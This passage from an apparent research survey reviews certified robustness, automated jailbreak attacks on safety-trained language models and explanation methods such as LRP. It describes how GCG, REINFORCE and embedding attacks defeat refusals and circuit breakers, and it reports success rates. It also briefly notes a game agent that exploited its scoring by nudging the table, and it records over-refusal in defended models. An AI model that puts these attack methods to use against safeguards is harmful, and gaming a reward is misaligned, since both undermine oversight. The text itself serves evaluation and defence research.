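However, this holds only for a model whose training the attacker could not influence. The 2018 experiments trained the model on the altered graph, so the attack also affected its weights. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2024) gives guarantees for that case, and *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) does so for false labels in the training data. At a medium strength of attack, the second method certified no items when applied to each one separately, but more than 40% when applied to all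 of them together, because the attacker must then fool them all with the same set of false labels. These label proofs apply to idealised networks with infinitely wide layers. The 2026 work on label and structure poisoning reports a label certificate that also works on much larger graphs.

### What a certificate leaves out

Cohen's radius measures a change in brightness values, which is a poor guide to a change in meaning. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees or shifting it slightly changes most of its pixels, so the altered image falls far outside the certified radius, although a person would hardly notice the difference. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) add in *Position* that many certified radii are so small that invisible attacks remain possible just beyond them.

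They also point out that a certificate doesn't show that an answer is right. A classifier that labels every picture a cat would get a perfect certificate every time. If an attacker has already altered a picture, the smoothed classifier may certify the wrong answer. In the laboratory, researchers know the right answers, so they can avoid this problem by measuring certified accuracy, which counts a certificate only if the answer is right. A company that receives a stranger's picture doesn't know the right answer, so it can't tell from the certificate whether someone has tampered with the picture.

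Cullen and colleagues therefore warn of "security theater", in which users hear the word "guarantee" and neglect other precautions. They acknowledge the counterargument that a limited guarantee is better than none. Their objection is mainly to how people present certificates and does not invalidate the proofs.

Computing time is another obstacle. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds on a graphics card of the time, while classifying it without a certificate, using 100 noisy copies, took 0.15 seconds. Bojchevski and colleagues used a million random samples, but their networks were small enough that this took about half a second per paper.

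The guarantee can also weaken as inputs grow. An attacker who changes all $d$ values of a picture equally can change each by $R/\sqrt{d}$. For a radius of 0.64, this is about three brightness steps in a 32-by-32-pixel picture, but only 0.4 in a 224-by-224 one. Cohen and colleagues argue that larger pictures tolerate more noise, because neighbouring pixels show nearly the same thing, so $\sigma$ and the radius can grow too. This argument works when the extra pixels show the same scene in more detail, but not for longer texts, where the extra words add new information.

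### Certificates for language models

Researchers have nevertheless tried to adapt smoothing to jailbreaks. SmoothLLM makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and uses the majority result. The idea is that some jailbreaks, especially those ending in computer-generated nonsense, stop working when a few characters change.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) sets out the guarantee, which assumes that the attacker's string is "$k$-unstable", meaning that it always fails once $k$ or more of its characters change. This assumption implies a minimum probability $\alpha$ that a single altered copy is harmless, and $\alpha$ determines the probability that at least half of the copies are harmless. With ten copies and an $\alpha$ of 0.8, for example, the defence would work 99.4% of the time.

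The proof assumes that an attack always fails once enough characters are changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this rarely holds, because an attack's success rate falls gradually as more characters change. The paper replaces "always fails" with "fails with at least a certain probability" and estimates that probability from two known attack methods. This is more realistic, but it gives up the main advantage of a proof, because it would not cover a new attack that tolerates changed characters better than those two.

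Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, stay closer to the original idea. Their method randomly removes parts of the user's text, combines the model's results on many such versions, and guarantees the outcome for any attack that changes up to a certain number of tokens. They report that on Llama 3 it cut the success rate of one type of automated attack from 84.2% to 1.2%, while the model kept 94.1% of its usefulness on harmless requests. These figures come from tests, and the proof covers only attacks within the token limit.

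That limit excludes most of the jailbreaks people share online. A certificate of this kind covers only close variants of a particular prompt, such as a plain request that the model refuses. Wrapping that request in one of the long role plays that Shen and colleagues collected adds hundreds of tokens, so the certificate no longer applies.

A larger radius would not necessarily help, because a single word such as "not" can reverse a request, and the model's answer should then change too. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) derives limits on what certificates can achieve for text whose meaning depends on a few critical words. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) aims to certify whole conversations, where an attacker can also spread a request over several messages.

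## How well do safety-trained language models withstand automated attacks?

Certificates for language models cover only small changes to a prompt, so researchers still learn most about a model's resistance by attacking it, often with a program that searches for a working prompt. Much of the German work on these automated attacks comes from TU Munich, where Leo Schwinn, Simon Geisler and Tim Beyer work with Stephan Günnemann. They often collaborate with researchers at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. They have developed attacks and a defence, and have criticised how their field measures both.

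### How the search works

The attacker starts with a request that the model would refuse and uses a program to find extra text that will make the model comply. The program usually measures its progress by the probability that the model begins its answer with a fixed, agreeable sentence, because a model that has begun to comply tends to continue.

With white-box access, the program can calculate the score's gradient, which shows how to change each number in the input to raise the score. This works well for pictures, because any pixel can become slightly brighter, but no word lies one per cent of the way from "apple" to "ladder", so the gradient often points to values that don't correspond to any word. Trying every text is also infeasible, because 20 free positions and a vocabulary of 65,000 tokens give about $10^{96}$ possibilities.

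The standard attack, GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), which Zou and colleagues published in 2023, uses the gradient only to shortlist replacements for single tokens. It then runs the model on several hundred of them, keeps the best and repeats. With the usual settings, this takes about 256,000 runs of the model for a single request.

In *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024) let each position hold a mixture of tokens during the search. A position might be 70% "apple", 20% "pear" and 10% "plum", and these shares can change gradually. If the gradient moves them to 0.9, 0.4 and −0.1, which aren't valid shares, the program replaces them with the nearest valid set, 0.75, 0.25 and 0, and "plum" drops out. A second correction pushes the mixture further towards a single token. After every step, the program takes the token with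 the largest share in each position, tests the resulting text on the model, and keeps the best text so far. In one example, the method reduced the choice from about 65,000 tokens per position to about ten.

On Vicuna, an open model with 7 billion weights, this attack succeeded on 87% of requests within a minute of computing time each. GCG reached 83% and an older gradient method 40%. The four-point lead over GCG could easily be chance, since there were only 100 requests and the team had tuned its settings on half of them. The more important result is that the attack was up to ten times faster than GCG, which helps developers who want to test a model on many requests. However, the test for success was crude, since it counted any answer that contained none of the stock refusal phrases on a list.

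### Scoring the whole answer

A model can begin agreeably and still not comply. In one case, an attack made Google's Gemma more than 60% likely to start with the chosen sentence, but the rest of the answer was harmless. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, therefore changed what the search is looking for. The program has the model write several answers $y$ to a candidate prompt $\tilde x$. An LLM judge gives each answer a score $R(y)$ for harmfulness, and the program looks for the prompt with the highest average score:

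$$\max_{\tilde x}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P(\cdot\,|\,\tilde x)}\big[R(y)\big]$$

REINFORCE, a method from 1992, uses these scores to guide the search. It weights each answer by its score minus the average score of the others. If three answers score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, their weights are 0.75, −0.30 and −0.45, so the program changes the prompt to make the first answer more likely and the other two less likely. The search therefore moves toward whichever harmful answer the particular model tends to give.

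The researchers tested this on 200 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of requests that a model should refuse. The table shows how often GCG succeeded with each goal.

| Model | Fixed opening | Whole answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1, 2 billion weights | 57% | 88% |
| Gemma 1.1, 7 billion | 63% | 87% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 32% | 56% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 35% | 73% |
| Vicuna 1.5, 7 billion | 86% | 95% |

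They also attacked a version of Llama 3 with "circuit breakers", a defence that disrupts the model's internal computation when it starts to produce harmful content. The success rate rose from 2% to 23%. The 50% reported in the paper's abstract covers only requests on which an ordinary attack had already worked against the undefended model, and the search started from harmful answers to those requests. By either figure, the defence had looked much stronger than it was because earlier attacks aimed at the wrong goal.

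However, the 23% may be too high. The same judge model guided the search and scored the attacks, so the search could have found answers that the judge wrongly scored as successes. Geisler's team saw no systematic problem in a random sample of answers, but the defended model's answers often broke down into stuttering text, which a judge model may misclassify.

### Attacks that don't need words

A language model first converts every token into an embedding. People who run an open-weight model on their own computer can skip the tokens and feed in embeddings that correspond to no word. The search for a successful attack is then as easy as it is for pictures. Users of a commercial chat service can't do this, because the service accepts only text.

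In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) attacked four open models, including Llama 2 and Mistral, by searching for effective input embeddings instead of words. For every model, the search produced a compliant answer to at least 99.4% of the requests at some point. It needed nine steps on average, and the researchers describe it as about 10,000 times faster than comparable attacks with words. Attackers who have the weights can also fine-tune the safety training away. Fine-tuning Llama 2 for 50 steps brought the success rate to 88.8%, while a single set of embeddings matched that after 30 steps and reached 93.6% after 90, using a quarter of the memory.

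The same attack can test "unlearning", a further round of training meant to remove particular knowledge, such as private data, from a model. One public version of Llama 2 had been trained this way to remove its knowledge of Harry Potter. The original model correctly answered 19 of 55 questions about the books, and the unlearned model only 2. With the best embedding attack, the unlearned model answered 17 correctly.

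This comparison favours the attack, because the original model had one try at each question, while the attacked model got credit if any of its many tries was right. With enough tries, some answers will be right by luck. Drawing 100 random answers per question, with no attack, recovered 28% of the answers. Counting any correct try is still appropriate for private data, because an attacker who can recognise the right answer needs to see it only once.

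### Training a model on attacks

A natural defence is to attack the model during training and teach it to refuse anyway. With GCG this is very slow, because every training step requires new attacks. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, used embedding attacks instead and asked whether the protection would carry over to attacks with words. The training has two nested parts:

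$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L_\theta(x+\delta)\Big]$$

The inner part searches for a small change $\delta$ to the request's embeddings that makes a harmful answer as likely as possible. The outer part then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to make that answer less likely and a refusal more likely. A model trained only this way could learn to refuse everything. To prevent this, one variant, CAT, adds ordinary conversations to the training data, and another, CAPO, penalises the model for moving too far from its original behaviour.

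R2D2, an earlier method based on GCG, took about 166 million passes through the network. CAPO took 553,000, a reported 299-fold reduction, and CAT took 234,000. A single weight update took 3.2 seconds instead of 26 minutes.

The next table compares models before and after training. The first three columns show attack success rates. AutoDAN repeatedly combines and alters existing jailbreaks, while PAIR uses a second language model to repeatedly rewrite the request.

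| Model and training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | Harmless requests answered | Chat quality (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini, CAPO | 25% → 0% | 12.5% → 0% | 40% → 0% | 97.5% → 90% | 8.1 → 7.5 |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAT | 25% → 5% | 12.5% → 2.5% | 40% → 40% | 97.5% → 65% | 8.1 → 7.4 |
| Gemma-2B, CAPO | 70% → 17.5% | 12.5% → 5% | 27.5% → 12.5% | 100% → 100% | 5.8 → 4.6 |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 87.5% → 17.5% | 65% → 0% | 90% → 77.5% | 100% → 100% | 6.7 → 5.8 |

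The protection carried over to GCG, although the models had never seen a GCG attack in this training. It was much less reliable against PAIR, whose prompts are ordinary sentences. All four models also became worse at conversation, and one refused a third of harmless requests such as how to bake a chocolate cake.

Phi-3-Mini trained with CAPO withstood all but one of the attacks Xhonneux and colleagues ran, though they write that it withstood every one. The exception, an attack that first shows the model many examples of compliant answers, still succeeded on 7 of 40 requests (down from 34). When they removed the limit on the size of $\delta$, the embedding attack broke all the trained models. The training therefore helps a company that lets customers send only text, but it doesn't stop a determined person who has the weights.

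Xhonneux and colleagues also found that the R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" as well as dangerous requests beginning with "Tell me", but answered both kinds when the user began with "Could you please". Nearly all the training requests were commands, and the model seems to have learned partly to refuse commands. This didn't show up in its test scores because the test requests were commands too.

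### Small samples and hidden settings

Each percentage in the table above comes from 40 requests. Zero successes in 40 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of almost 9%, at the usual 95% confidence level. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) present this as a problem across the field, and include the group's own work among their examples. Common collections contain 100 to 500 harmful requests, and researchers often use only some of them. Even with 150 requests, a measured rate of 50% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 42% to 58%. Few papers report this uncertainty. Beyer and colleagues calculate that some key results from OpenAI researchers would be inconclusive if they used only public data sets.

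Settings that a paper may not mention can matter as much as the choice of attack. Beyer's team ran GCG against Llama 3.1 8B with several settings that a careful researcher might choose.

| Setting | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Meta's recommended prompt format, strict filter | 77% |
| Format from a popular software library, strict filter | 85% |
| Meta's format, looser filter that allows unusual characters | 73% |
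| Meta's format, weights rounded to save memory | 71% |
| No system message | 47% |

The filter removes text that a user couldn't send. On Llama 2, mishandling a single invisible space character lowered the attack's success rate by 28%. If one paper reports a success rate of 85% and the next reports 71% with a new defence, the defence may therefore have had no effect.

Developers also often train and test a defence on requests from the same source, so the model can learn the style of the collection, as the R2D2 model did with commands. Beyer and colleagues recommend fixed, separate sets for training and testing, and new hidden test sets at regular intervals, perhaps every quarter. They also want researchers to test ideas on a small official subset but report main results on the full set. They concede that attacks need so much computing time that many academic groups can't easily do this.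 But when every group picks its own small subset, the next group has to rerun all the older methods to compare them, which takes more computing time in total.

### When the judge is wrong

An LLM judge usually classifies answers as harmful or harmless, as in the jailbreak studies at CISPA. Suppose an attack produces 1,000 answers, 100 of them harmful, and the judge flags 90% of the harmful answers and 20% of the harmless ones.

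| | Judge says harmful | Judge says harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Really harmless | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Total | 270 | 730 | 1,000 |

The judge classifies 810 of the 1,000 answers correctly, but the reported success rate is 27% when the true rate is 10%. A second attack could yield only 50 harmful answers but garble the rest, so that the judge wrongly flags 30% of the harmless ones. Its reported rate would be 33%, making it appear more effective than the first attack when it is less so.

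Repeated attempts make a failed attack more likely to be counted as a success. The Best-of-N attack sends a request up to 10,000 times with small random typing errors and counts as successful if the judge flags any of the answers. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, and its errors are independent, an attack that gets 1,000 harmless answers will be counted as successful 63% of the time.

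In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), Schwinn and colleagues in Munich and Montreal measured how reliable automated judges are in practice. They ran five attacks, including Best-of-N and the REINFORCE version of GCG, on four open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. A first judge picked out the answers it classified as harmful, and people rated 6,642 of these on a scale from refusal to full compliance. By the paper's counts, people found only 1,437 (22%) harmful, though the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers. The researchers then gave a balanced selection of the answers to four other judges, including Meta's LlamaGuard-3. On average, these judges did only slightly better than chance.

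The title's comparison somewhat understates the judges' accuracy. The test included only answers that another judge had already flagged, which removed the plain refusals that any judge would classify correctly and left the confusing cases. In an ordinary evaluation, where most answers are refusals, a judge would be right far more often. But the successes that papers report are the answers a judge has flagged, so the finding still undermines published success rates. The human raters also assessed whether the model tried to comply, not whether its instructions would work, so even their count is a poor measure of practical danger.

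*A Coin Flip for Safety* suggests multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision. In the invented table, 90 of the 270 flagged answers are actually harmful, so the precision is one third and the corrected rate is 9%. This is slightly below the true 10% because the correction ignores the ten harmful answers that the judge missed. The method also requires people to check a sample of answers for each attack and each model, since precision measured on one attack may not hold for the next. The researchers also published a set of requests on which judges are more consistent, which makes results more reliable but leaves out subtle kinds of harm.

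### The case for simpler tests

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, trace many of these problems to the question itself. They define adversarial alignment as an aligned model's ability to keep to its intended objective when someone manipulates its input. This combines two questions: what the model should refuse and whether an attacker can change its behaviour. Some benchmarks, for example, count reproducing copyrighted text as a failure, although some developers never trained their models to avoid it. Such a model then looks vulnerable when it is only following a different policy.

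Some researchers fear a repeat of what happened with image classifiers, where other researchers broke more than 50 published defences, often with existing attacks. Image researchers could at least check their tests by letting the attacker change a picture without limit. Such an attacker can always win by replacing the picture with another one, so if a defence appears to survive, the test must be faulty. Language models lack such a check, because automated attacks often fail even against undefended models, and as of 2024 skilled people still did better than programs. A low success rate may therefore mean only that the attack was weak. Independent retests, which eventually exposed the bad image defences, are also much more expensive for language models.

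The paper proposes studying smaller problems with clear answers. Researchers could test whether an attack gets a model to use words from a fixed list of slurs, which a simple program can check without a judge. Or they could train a model to reveal a key only after a particular secret input. They would then know that a successful input exists, so any failure to find it would be due to the search program. The paper also recommends that academics work mainly on open models and that companies keep fixed versions of their models available for research.

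Schwinn and colleagues raise the main objection themselves. Real attackers face a whole product with filters and monitoring, and people have found some of the most effective jailbreaks, such as simple rephrasings, by experimenting with real systems. A defence could do well on the slur test and still fail against these. The group's REINFORCE paper, from the same month, supports this objection. The probability of a fixed opening sentence is the kind of simple objective that the position paper recommends, yet it made circuit breakers look almost unbreakable. Simple objectives are useful for comparing two search programs, but they are poor measures of how safe a model is.

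### Has safety training become harder to defeat?

Safety training has become harder to defeat with older attacks. Continuous adversarial training makes the GCG attack fail far more often, and even university groups can afford it. Researchers are still developing the method, for example in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026). But a defence can do well against the attacks of its time and badly against the next one, as circuit breakers did. The Munich results don't suggest that safety training has become a serious obstacle for people who have a model's weights.

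It is much less clear how well the leading commercial models withstand automated attacks. Some companies updated their models soon after Zou and colleagues showed in 2023 that GCG prompts found on open models also worked on commercial ones. Schwinn and colleagues point out that outsiders can't tell whether the models themselves became more robust or the companies added filters. The difference may not matter to customers, and filters have done well in tests, but it matters to anyone who wants to know whether the training works. *A Coin Flip for Safety* excluded commercial models, partly because companies change them without notice and often suspended the researchers' accounts for sending harmful requests. None of the Munich studies attacks a flagship model from 2026.

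In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) reviewed 373 studies and called for tests that fix the model version and the number of attempts in advance. To compare safety over time convincingly, researchers would need to run the same attacks, with the same budget, on fixed model versions from successive years, and add new attacks designed for each model. People would also have to check the answers the judge flags, because a change in the models' writing style could otherwise be mistaken for a change in their safety.

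## Can researchers find out why a model decided as it did?

Researchers in Berlin have worked for more than a decade on identifying which parts of an input led to a model's answer. They include Klaus-Robert Müller of TU Berlin and BIFOLD, and Wojciech Samek and Sebastian Lapuschkin of the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute. Their best-known method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), dates from 2015. It scores each pixel or word by how much it contributed to a particular answer.

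### Passing the score back

A neural network computes in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes the sum on. LRP retraces this in reverse. It starts from the output score, such as 10 for "horse", and treats it as relevance to be shared out. Each unit $j$ divides its relevance $R_j$ among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed, and each input $i$ adds up the shares it receives:

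$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of input $i$ to unit $j$, usually the input's value times the weight. The relevance scores within each layer add up to the original score.

An invented network has two inputs, 2 and 1. Unit A computes 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8, and unit B computes 0.5 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 4. The output is 0.5 × 8 + 1.5 × 4 = 10, so A contributed 4 and B contributed 6.

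| | Relevance | Passed to first input | Passed to second input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 4 | 6/8 of 4 = 3 | 2/8 of 4 = 1 |
| Unit B | 6 | 1/4 of 6 = 1.5 | 3/4 of 6 = 4.5 |
| Total | 10 | 4.5 | 5.5 |

The second input is half as large as the first but gets more relevance because it accounts for most of B. For a picture, the software colours each pixel by its score to produce a heatmap.

The simple rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel out. If a unit receives 5.1 and −5, a relevance of 1 splits into 51 and −50. Researchers therefore add a small number to the denominator, or count only the positive contributions. This choice affects how far the heatmaps can be trusted.

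### The photographer's tag

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues used LRP to compare two image classifiers. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading people's faces, and failed when it couldn't see them (*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, 2024).

One classifier used Fisher vectors, an older method that summarises local patterns. The other was a deep neural network pre-trained on ImageNet. On the horses in PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs, they scored almost the same, with an average precision of 80% and 82%. But the deep network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, while the older classifier's highlighted the lower left corner, where some photographs had a tag naming their source. About a fifth of the horse pictures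 had such a tag, and nobody seems to have noticed in almost ten years of using the collection.

When the researchers then removed the tag from a horse photograph, the older classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the deep network's answer hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car, the older classifier's answer changed to "horse". These edits are stronger evidence than the heatmap because they change only the suspected cause. The problem had not shown up in the accuracy score because the test pictures came from the same collection and had the same tags.

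### Searching thousands of heatmaps

Nobody can look through a heatmap for every picture in a large collection. Lapuschkin's team therefore developed Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy, which groups them automatically:

1. Compute a heatmap for every picture of a class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size.
3. Group them by similarity with spectral clustering, a standard method for finding groups in data.
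4. Check how clearly the groups separate, and show the distinct ones to a person.

If the classifier relied on the tag in two photographs of horses, both heatmaps are bright in the same corner, even if the photographs look completely different. SpRAy found that the older classifier recognised horses in four ways: by the horse and rider, by hurdles and other riding equipment, by the tag in upright pictures, and by the tag in wide ones.

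It also found a fault in the deep network, which had seemed sound on the horse pictures. The network accepts only square pictures, so the software had padded the others by repeating their edge pixels. On aeroplane pictures this usually produced plain blue strips, which the network had learned to use. Changing the padding strongly affected its output. The researchers had missed this when they inspected heatmaps of all 20 classes by eye.

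A person still has to decide which of the groups SpRAy finds are a problem. For example, hurdles are a reasonable hint that a horse is nearby, but a classifier that relies on them will miss horses in a field. SpRAy also depends on where a cue appears in the image, so a misleading cue whose position varies would probably be harder to find.

The team also examined a network that played a pinball video game better than people do. Its heatmaps did not highlight the flippers. The network had learned to score indefinitely by nudging the table just gently enough to avoid a penalty, a strategy that would be unlikely to work on a real machine.

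### Does the heatmap depend on the model?

A heatmap that highlights a horse can look convincing without depending on the model, because a program that only traces outlines would highlight the horse too. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested explanations for this dependence in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, which destroyed what it had learned. They also trained networks on shuffled labels. A faithful explanation should change in both cases.

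Heatmaps from guided backpropagation, a popular method, barely changed when the weights did. Heatmaps of the plain gradient passed both tests, as did those from Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse map from one of the network's late layers. Multiplying the gradient by the input gave a mixed result. The positive and negative scores were scrambled, but the object's outline remained visible, so a person could easily have mistaken the map for a valid explanation.

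This last result also concerns LRP. Adebayo and colleagues point out that one form of LRP gives the same scores as gradient times input in certain simple networks, and the invented network above is one. *When Explanations Lie* (2019) raises a further objection to methods that modify the backward calculation. These methods can produce much the same pattern whatever the output, for example when every layer passes back only positive shares, so they don't explain the decision faithfully.

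*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), a reply partly funded through BIFOLD, disputes the tests' value for judging explanations. A method that produced random noise would pass, because its maps would change every time. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task. If a picture contains only one object, most methods will highlight it whatever the model's weights are. When each picture contained two objects and only one determined the label, even guided backpropagation passed.

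So the test result alone doesn't prove that a method is useless or that a heatmap is right. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) notes that some of the criticised methods have been good at finding accidental cues. The dispute doesn't undermine the horse result, because the researchers confirmed it by editing the pictures. Without such a check, a heatmap only suggests where to look. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces many failures to choices that papers leave unstated, such as which value represents an absent feature, and to people interpreting the scores as causal.

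### Correcting the explanation

Researchers who find a misleading cue can collect new data without it, but this is often expensive. In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) instead let an expert correct the model's explanation. The model shows its answer with a heatmap. If the answer is right but the heatmap highlights something irrelevant, the expert marks that area and the model is retrained.

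The Darmstadt team used the expert's marks in two ways. One was to add copies of each picture to the training data, with the marked part randomised and the label unchanged. The researchers tried this on small pictures of clothes, to which they had added a corner patch. The patch's shade indicated the label in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. Test accuracy was 48% without corrections, 82% with one altered copy per picture, and 85% with three.

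The other way adds a penalty to the training error:

$$L = L_{\text{answers}} + \lambda \sum_d (A_d\,g_d)^2$$

Here $A_d$ is 1 in areas the expert has marked as irrelevant and 0 elsewhere, and $g_d$ measures how strongly the answer depends on area $d$. The factor $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. (The full formula also has a standard term that keeps the weights small.)

In the main experiment, the researchers photographed small discs cut from healthy sugar beet leaves and from leaves infected with a leaf disease. They used a hyperspectral camera, which records many more wavelengths than an ordinary one. A network distinguished the two groups with 99% accuracy, and the team was suspicious because the task is hard. Grad-CAM showed that for infected leaves the network relied mainly on the agar, the jelly on which the discs lay. The agar under infected leaves reflected light differently.

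A plant biologist decided that the background was never a valid reason, and the team retrained the network with the penalty. Its heatmaps then highlighted the leaf, often the disease spots. The researchers checked this independently by replacing the background in the test pictures.

| Background in the test pictures | Accuracy before correction | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99% | 95% |
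| Average colour of the background | 81% | 87% |
| Average colour of the whole picture | 50% | 82% |

These figures give both classes equal weight, so 50% is no better than guessing. The check matters because the training directly rewards a better-looking heatmap, which a network might produce while still using the agar in a way the heatmap doesn't show. The correction clearly helped, but the background still seems to have some influence, since the accuracy would otherwise have stayed at 95%. With pictures from an ordinary colour camera, no setting the team tried made the network fully ignore the background.

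They also retrained a deep network that had learned to rely on the horse tag. After retraining, its heatmaps no longer highlighted the tag, and its accuracy on five classes fell from 78% to 73%. Part of that fall may be because the network no longer used the tag to identify horses.

The method assumes that the heatmap accurately shows what the model used and that the expert knows which features are irrelevant. Identifying irrelevant features was easy for the agar, where one rule covered every picture, but it would be harder for a disease whose signs nobody knows yet. Marking areas also can't correct a model that relies on the wrong property of the right object, such as its colour. *Right for the Right Concept* (2020) therefore moves the corrections from pixels to concepts.

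### Heatmaps made to order

In a separate test with 106 people, Schramowski and colleagues found that wrong explanations reduced trust in a model even when its answers were right. Anyone who wants people to trust or distrust a model therefore has a reason to fake its explanations. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, 2019), a paper from Müller's group, showed how to do this.

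The attacker picks the heatmap $h^t$ that the victim should see, and a program searches for a slightly altered picture $x'$ that minimises

$$\|h(x') - h^t\|^2 + \gamma\,\|g(x') - g(x)\|^2.$$

The first part brings the heatmap $h$ close to the chosen one, and the second keeps the network's output $g$ the same as for the original picture $x$. In one demonstration, a picture of a dog got the heatmap of a cat. In another, the heatmap contained text saying that it had been manipulated.

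The team tested six explanation methods, including LRP, on 100 random pictures each. The new heatmaps closely resembled the chosen ones, the changes to the pictures were hardly visible, and the network's classification never changed. Three other networks gave similar results.

Dombrowski and colleagues explain this with geometry. Someone who walks along a contour line on a rocky hillside stays at the same height, but the direction of the steepest slope can turn sharply at every edge. Similarly, a small change to the input can leave a network's score unchanged while its gradient changes direction. The edges come from the units' activation function, which outputs zero for negative sums and so has a kink at zero. Using a rounded version of this function to compute the heatmap, but not to classify, largely restored the original heatmaps and made new attacks harder, though not impossible.

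The attack on a picture requires white-box access, and few outsiders would gain much from it. A model's owner may have a stronger motive. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) shows that explanations can also be manipulated by retraining the model, without changing the pictures. A bank could retrain its credit model this way to hide from an inspector that the model relies on applicants' sex.

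### Certified heatmaps

*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025), from CISPA and the neighbouring Max Planck Institute for Informatics, offers a guarantee against the first of these attacks. It adapts the noise-and-vote method that certifies a classifier's answers. The adapted method adds random noise to 100 copies of a picture, computes a heatmap for each, and marks the top $K$ per cent of pixels as important and the rest as unimportant. It certifies a pixel that gets the same mark in clearly more than 75% of the copies and leaves any other pixel undecided.

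With noise of standard deviation 0.15, the certified radius is 0.15 × 0.67, or 0.10. A change of that size, spread evenly over all the colour values, shifts each by about a fifteenth of a brightness step. Manipulations beyond the radius can therefore still be invisible, and the certificate does not rule them out. Many certificates for a classifier's answers have the same limit.

Anani and colleagues also used the certification method to compare 12 explanation methods on up to five ImageNet classifiers, with 100 photographs. LRP and RISE, which covers random parts of the picture and measures how the output changes, did best overall. At the level of single pixels, the other methods that pass scores or gradients back through the network received almost no certificates.

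However, a stable heatmap may still be uninformative. On one network, plain gradients and guided backpropagation gave very stable maps when computed at the last layer with spatial detail, but the maps were regular grids. When the researchers combined four pictures into one, the grids picked out the right picture no better than chance. A certificate also doesn't help against a model that its owner has retrained to mislead, because it guarantees only that the same model's heatmap is stable.

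### Language models and concepts

Language models are harder to explain in this way. Their attention layers, which let each word draw on other words, multiply quantities that both depend on the input, and there is no natural way to divide credit for a product between its factors. In 3 × 4 = 12, for example, changing either factor to zero would make the product zero. Early versions of LRP for these models applied LRP's rules only inside the attention blocks, according to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025).

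Achtibat, Lapuschkin, Samek and colleagues presented a fuller version, AttnLRP, in 2024. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses an efficient form that needs only one backward pass, like an ordinary gradient calculation but with a few rules changed. Covering up one word at a time would require running the model once for each word.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) reports that the two approaches don't always agree. Leaving out words is an imperfect standard, though. If a film review says "awful" twice, removing just one may not change the model's verdict, even though the word decided it. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) reports that earlier versions of LRP gave no relevance to the position of words, even though position distinguishes "dog bites man" from "man bites dog".

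Scores for words or pixels still don't show how the model interpreted them. Concept relevance propagation, which Achtibat and colleagues published in 2023, connects heatmaps to concepts inside the network. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) gives each neuron an embedding, so people can search a model for a concept or compare two models. A separate AI model supplies these embeddings, so SemanticLens could miss a concept that this separate model represents poorly.

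*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts such scores for inputs with mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the calculation itself. Researchers in that field often use activation patching, in which they copy one component's activation from one run of a model into another and see how the answer changes. This is slow because every component needs its own run. *RelP* (2025) uses relevance propagation to estimate the results. On eight models with up to 7 billion weights, its estimates were closer to the real patching results than the usual gradient-based estimates were, especially for some types of component. The comparison used 100 prompts of one simple kind, in which the model must identify which of two people a sentence refers to, so it is weak evidence about longer answers or larger models.

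## How is an AI system tested and certified in Germany?

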